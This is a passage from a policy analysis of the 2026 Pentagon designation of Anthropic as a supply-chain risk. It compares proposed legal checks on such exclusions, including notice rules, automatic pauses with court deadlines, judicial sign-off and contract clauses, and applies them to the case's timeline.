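The ban on certain reasons for exclusion would change the law most. It would protect an American company from being excluded for insisting on its contract rights or refusing an official's proposed terms. The same protections would cover foreign suppliers unless Pentagon reviewers have found them to be under foreign control or influence.

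Whitesides also included an emergency exception. If an imminent threat required it, the department could exclude the company first, but within three days it would have to give the company its reasons and explain the threat to Congress. Secret evidence would go to Congress in a classified annex. Three days is a reasonable deadline, since contractors get about as long to report an excluded supplier's products.

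The amendment's main gap is that it doesn't change section 4713. If Congress changed only section 3252, a future Secretary could rely on section 4713 instead, which doesn't ban punishing a company for its contract terms.

### The prospects in 2027

The committee approved the defense bill late on June 4 (Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026)). Whitesides's amendment was in a package with dozens of others from both parties. Several of the others are in the bill that the committee sent to the House on June 15, so his text is very likely in it too (U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026)). By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate's version had passed only its committee (Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*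 (2026)).

The package is encouraging for supporters, because committees usually reserve such packages for amendments both parties can accept. A ban on punishing suppliers for their terms failed on a party-line vote in March, but a similar ban got much further three months later as part of a technical change to procurement law. In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) sees attempts to check the Pentagon's power in both chambers' bills, after disagreements over the war with Iran and the dismissal of senior officers.

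The House and Senate still have to agree on one text, and their negotiators often drop provisions that only one chamber wants. If they don't finish before the new Congress meets in January 2027, the bill expires and its supporters have to start again.

Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026). From January they will choose the committee chairs and decide which amendments get a vote. Several senior Democrats who work on defense and intelligence sided with Anthropic. Chris Coons, the leading Democrat on the Senate panel that funds the Pentagon, called the company's two limits "commonsense policies" (Office of Sen. Chris Coons, *Ranking Member Coons statement on Pentagon–Anthropic dispute*, 2026). Mark Warner, the leading Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, called the March injunction a victory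 for national security (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner Welcomes Court Pausing Hegseth’s Designation of Anthropic*, 2026).

Some Republicans may join them on narrower questions. In June, House members from both parties asked the Commerce Department to justify its restrictions on Anthropic's models (Duncan, 2026, *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions*). Hill also said in March that he wanted to keep working with Liccardo on AI policy.

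President Trump can veto any of these bills, and Congress rarely overrides a veto. The defense bill has the best chance of becoming law because both parties want one to pass every year. Congress overrode Trump's veto of the 2021 defense act, its only override of his first term. A notice requirement in the defense bill is therefore fairly likely to become law by the end of 2027, but a separate bill reversing the Anthropic exclusion would probably fail.

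### Who may be designated, and who signs

Many of Anthropic's supporters would reserve supply-chain-risk designations for foreign adversaries. An industry group quoted in NOTUS's *Republicans Want to Protect the AI Industry as the Pentagon Cracks Down* wants officials to settle contract disputes by negotiation and keep designations for real emergencies. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand takes a similar view in her office's *Gillibrand Statement On DOD’s Dangerous Designation Of Anthropic As A Supply-Chain Risk* (2026), as does the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

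A rule based on a supplier's nationality would leave a dangerous gap. In 2020 investigators found that Russian spies had hidden malicious code in updates from SolarWinds, a Texas software company. The government needs to be able to remove such a product at once, even if the supplier is American and did nothing wrong on purpose. Congress could avoid the gap by making the rule depend on who would carry out the sabotage instead of where the supplier is based. If it replaced "any person" in section 4713 with "an adversary", the term used in section 3252, the law would still cover a hacked American supplier but not one that openly refuses a contract term.

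This change would make it easier for a company to win, but not faster. Hegseth designated Anthropic under section 3252 even though that statute already required an adversary, and the company still had to wait for a judge to stop him.

Another proposal would require someone outside the dispute to approve the finding of risk before it takes effect. Whitesides would give this role to the chief acquisition officer, who would add expertise but little independence because he works for the Secretary. An inspector general would be better placed to refuse, though Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025. Hardly anyone in the executive branch can safely disagree when the president has publicly ordered the result, as he did on February 27.

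A judge could review the Pentagon's decision to exclude a supplier under rules like those for wiretapping suspected spies. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has heard secret applications for such wiretaps since 1979. In an emergency, the attorney general can approve a wiretap immediately but must apply to the court within seven days. Similarly, the Pentagon could exclude a supplier at once and show a judge its secret evidence within a week. However, the court normally hears only from the government and approves nearly every application, so the company would need a lawyer with a security clearance to argue against the exclusion.

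### A deadline for the court

Congress could also require courts to rule on interim relief by a deadline. It set a similar deadline in a 2004 law on the rights of crime victims. A victim who thinks a trial judge has violated those rights can go to an appeals court, which must decide within 72 hours unless both sides agree to a longer wait. Supply chain cases are more complicated, but a 14-day limit would be realistic. Judge Lin took 17 days over a much larger set of claims, and the D.C. Circuit took 28 days to refuse a stay.

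Judges may dislike such a deadline, because they need time to read a technical record and other urgent cases would have to wait. The law also has to specify what happens if the court misses the deadline. A busy court can ignore a deadline that has no consequences, but if the exclusion lapses automatically, a slow judge could let a dangerous product back into military systems. Pausing the exclusion from when the company sues until the court's deadline avoids the second problem, because the exclusion would then resume unless the judges stopped it.

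### Contracts that plan for a dispute

Companies can protect themselves through their contracts without waiting for Congress. A transition clause would keep the product available for a fixed period, perhaps six months, while the agency found a replacement. Federal service contracts already use a standard clause that can keep a supplier working for up to 90 days after its contract ends. In return, the agency could promise to end the relationship only by ordinary cancellation unless it found evidence of deliberate sabotage.

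The government has already secured part of this arrangement without giving anything in return. Constantin reports that a June 2026 presidential memorandum barred AI suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model the military depends on unless the government approves. If Anthropic had accepted such a clause in February, Michael would have had less reason to fear a sudden shutdown. The company could probably have done so while keeping its two limits, since it had already offered to help with a transition.

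A second clause could send disputes over what a limit means to a neutral expert with a security clearance, on the British timetable of 28 days. Suppose the Pentagon wants to use Claude to match phone records with names, and Anthropic considers this mass surveillance. The contract has to specify whether the Pentagon can proceed during those 28 days. If it can, the limit doesn't protect anyone in the meantime, but if it can't, a supplier can stop an operation for a month by raising a dispute. A workable compromise might let the military proceed only when lives were at immediate risk, and require it to keep a full record for the expert.

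An expert could interpret terms both sides signed, but couldn't make the government sign them. Hegseth's policy of accepting only "any lawful use" would have ruled out this clause in February, because the clause depends on a limit that the Pentagon refused to include in the contract.

### How the designs compare

The table compares how fast the procedures and proposals work, whether they are independent of the official applying the pressure, how they handle emergencies and secrets, and whether they cover informal pressure.

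| Design | Speed | Independence | Emergencies and secrets | Informal pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO bid protest | Pause within days, decision within 100 | Strong | Written override | None |
| French *référé-liberté* | 48 hours | Strong | Hard to test secret evidence | Some |
| German objection | Immediate pause | Depends on a court's review of any override | Written override | None |
| British adjudication | 28 days | Strong | Poor without a cleared adjudicator | Little |
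| Notice before exclusion | 30 days' warning | Weak, since the same official decides | Reasons within three days | None |
| Automatic pause with a 14-day court deadline | Immediate pause | Strong | Written override, reviewed by a judge | None |
| Designations only for adversaries | No faster than now | Strong once in court | Works if it covers hacked suppliers | None |
| Sign-off by a judge | Before the exclusion, or within a week | Strong | Good | None |
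| Ban on retaliation | No faster than now | Strong once in court | Unaffected | Some, if it covers threats |
| Transition and neutral-decision clauses | About 28 days | Strong | Good for continuity, poor for urgent operations | Little |

Informal pressure is the hardest to deal with. Most of these designs work only if there is an order to pause or review, and an official who expects a pause has more reason to pressure the company by phone instead. A ban on retaliation could cover the call, but the company would have to admit that it was threatened and then wait for a court. Congress could also require officials to write down any request that an AI company change its limits and report it to a committee within a few days. These records would give companies evidence they now lack, though they wouldn't stop the pressure.

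The two most promising checks on formal exclusions are notice before exclusion and an automatic pause with a court deadline. Notice is promising because Congress has a written text for it, with some support from both parties. Sign-off by a judge rates about as well as the pause, but it would need a new secret procedure and give the company less chance to take part.

An automatic pause could leave a dangerous supplier in place. If a company has been hacked, spies could use two more weeks to copy military plans or disable a weapon. Officials often can't publish the evidence without revealing how they got it, and a company acting for a foreign government would sue just to get the pause.

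Letting an official override the pause would deal with most of this danger, provided the official gives written reasons at once and a judge reviews them within about three days. The official could put secret reasons in a sealed document. During the pause, the Pentagon could still stop running the product on its own systems and refuse new versions, but it couldn't order other contractors to drop the company.

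The government's timetable in the Anthropic case suggests that a two-week delay is often tolerable. Trump gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Claude, and the department's chief technology officer said in September that about 90 percent of its classified AI work had moved to other suppliers. The transition was long partly because the military relied heavily on Claude, so its length doesn't prove that officials thought the product safe. But a department that keeps using a product for six months can usually wait two weeks before banning it elsewhere.

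Officials may still override the pause every time, with as little explanation as Hegseth gave for using the urgent procedure in section 4713. To deter this, the pause should resume immediately if the judge finds their reasons inadequate, and the government should not be able to rely on a better explanation until the company has answered it.

### February and March under faster rules

The next table applies the two designs to the section 4713 exclusion, assuming Congress had extended Whitesides's notice rule to that statute. The pause lasts 14 days from when the company sues, and a judge reviews any override within three days.

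| | What happened in 2026 | With notice before exclusion | With an automatic pause and court deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic gets the reasons | March 19 | March 4, or by March 6 in an emergency | March 9, if Hegseth overrides the pause |
| The exclusion applies | From March 3 | From April 3 at the earliest, or March 3 in an emergency | March 3 to 9, then paused unless Hegseth overrides |
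| A court first rules on it | April 8 | No deadline | By March 23, or March 12 after an override |

Under the notice rule, Hegseth could not have announced a final decision on February 27. Anthropic received a notice on March 4, so its 30 days would have run until April 3, the day after Judge Lin's injunction against the wider ban took effect. No exclusion would have applied to contractors during those 30 days, and Anthropic could have corrected mistakes about its technology before Hegseth decided. Congress would also have received an explanation before the exclusion began. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported on March 6 that the Pentagon notified lawmakers only after Hegseth had signed the exclusion.

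Hegseth would probably have declared an emergency, as he did under the existing law. The exclusion would still have begun on March 3, but Anthropic would have received the reasons three days before it sued instead of ten days afterward. Its lawyers could have challenged the risk memorandum in their first filings.

Whitesides's ban on punishing a supplier for its terms might have changed the result as well as the timing. It would have barred the government from excluding Anthropic for its refusal, which the D.C. Circuit accepted as grounds for the exclusion. The government could have answered that it excluded Anthropic because the company's limits made the product unreliable, regardless of any refusal. Judges might have accepted that, but it would have been harder to argue after Hegseth had offered to drop the threat in return for a signature.

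The automatic pause would have helped sooner, and a company that knew about it would have sued sooner. Anthropic could have filed its petition for review on March 4, the day the notice arrived, and the exclusion would then have applied for about a day before the pause began. In the earlier example of a company losing $20 million a week, a full pause until the ruling would remove the $80 million cost of a four-week wait, but not the $200 million average loss from the chance that the court refuses relief.

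The court might well have refused, because a deadline wouldn't have changed how the judges weighed the military's needs against Anthropic's losses. With an override on March 9, the company could have lost on March 12 instead of April 8. But it would at least have known its position almost four weeks earlier, and the judges would have had to decide whether Hegseth's reasons for urgency were good enough, which they left open even in September.

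Neither design would have prevented the two social media posts of February 27 or the damage they did before Hegseth signed any document. To cover those first days, Congress would have to apply the pause to any senior official's public order to stop dealing with a named company. Anthropic could then have filed on Monday, March 2, and the agencies would have had to restore access that day or explain in writing why they couldn't.
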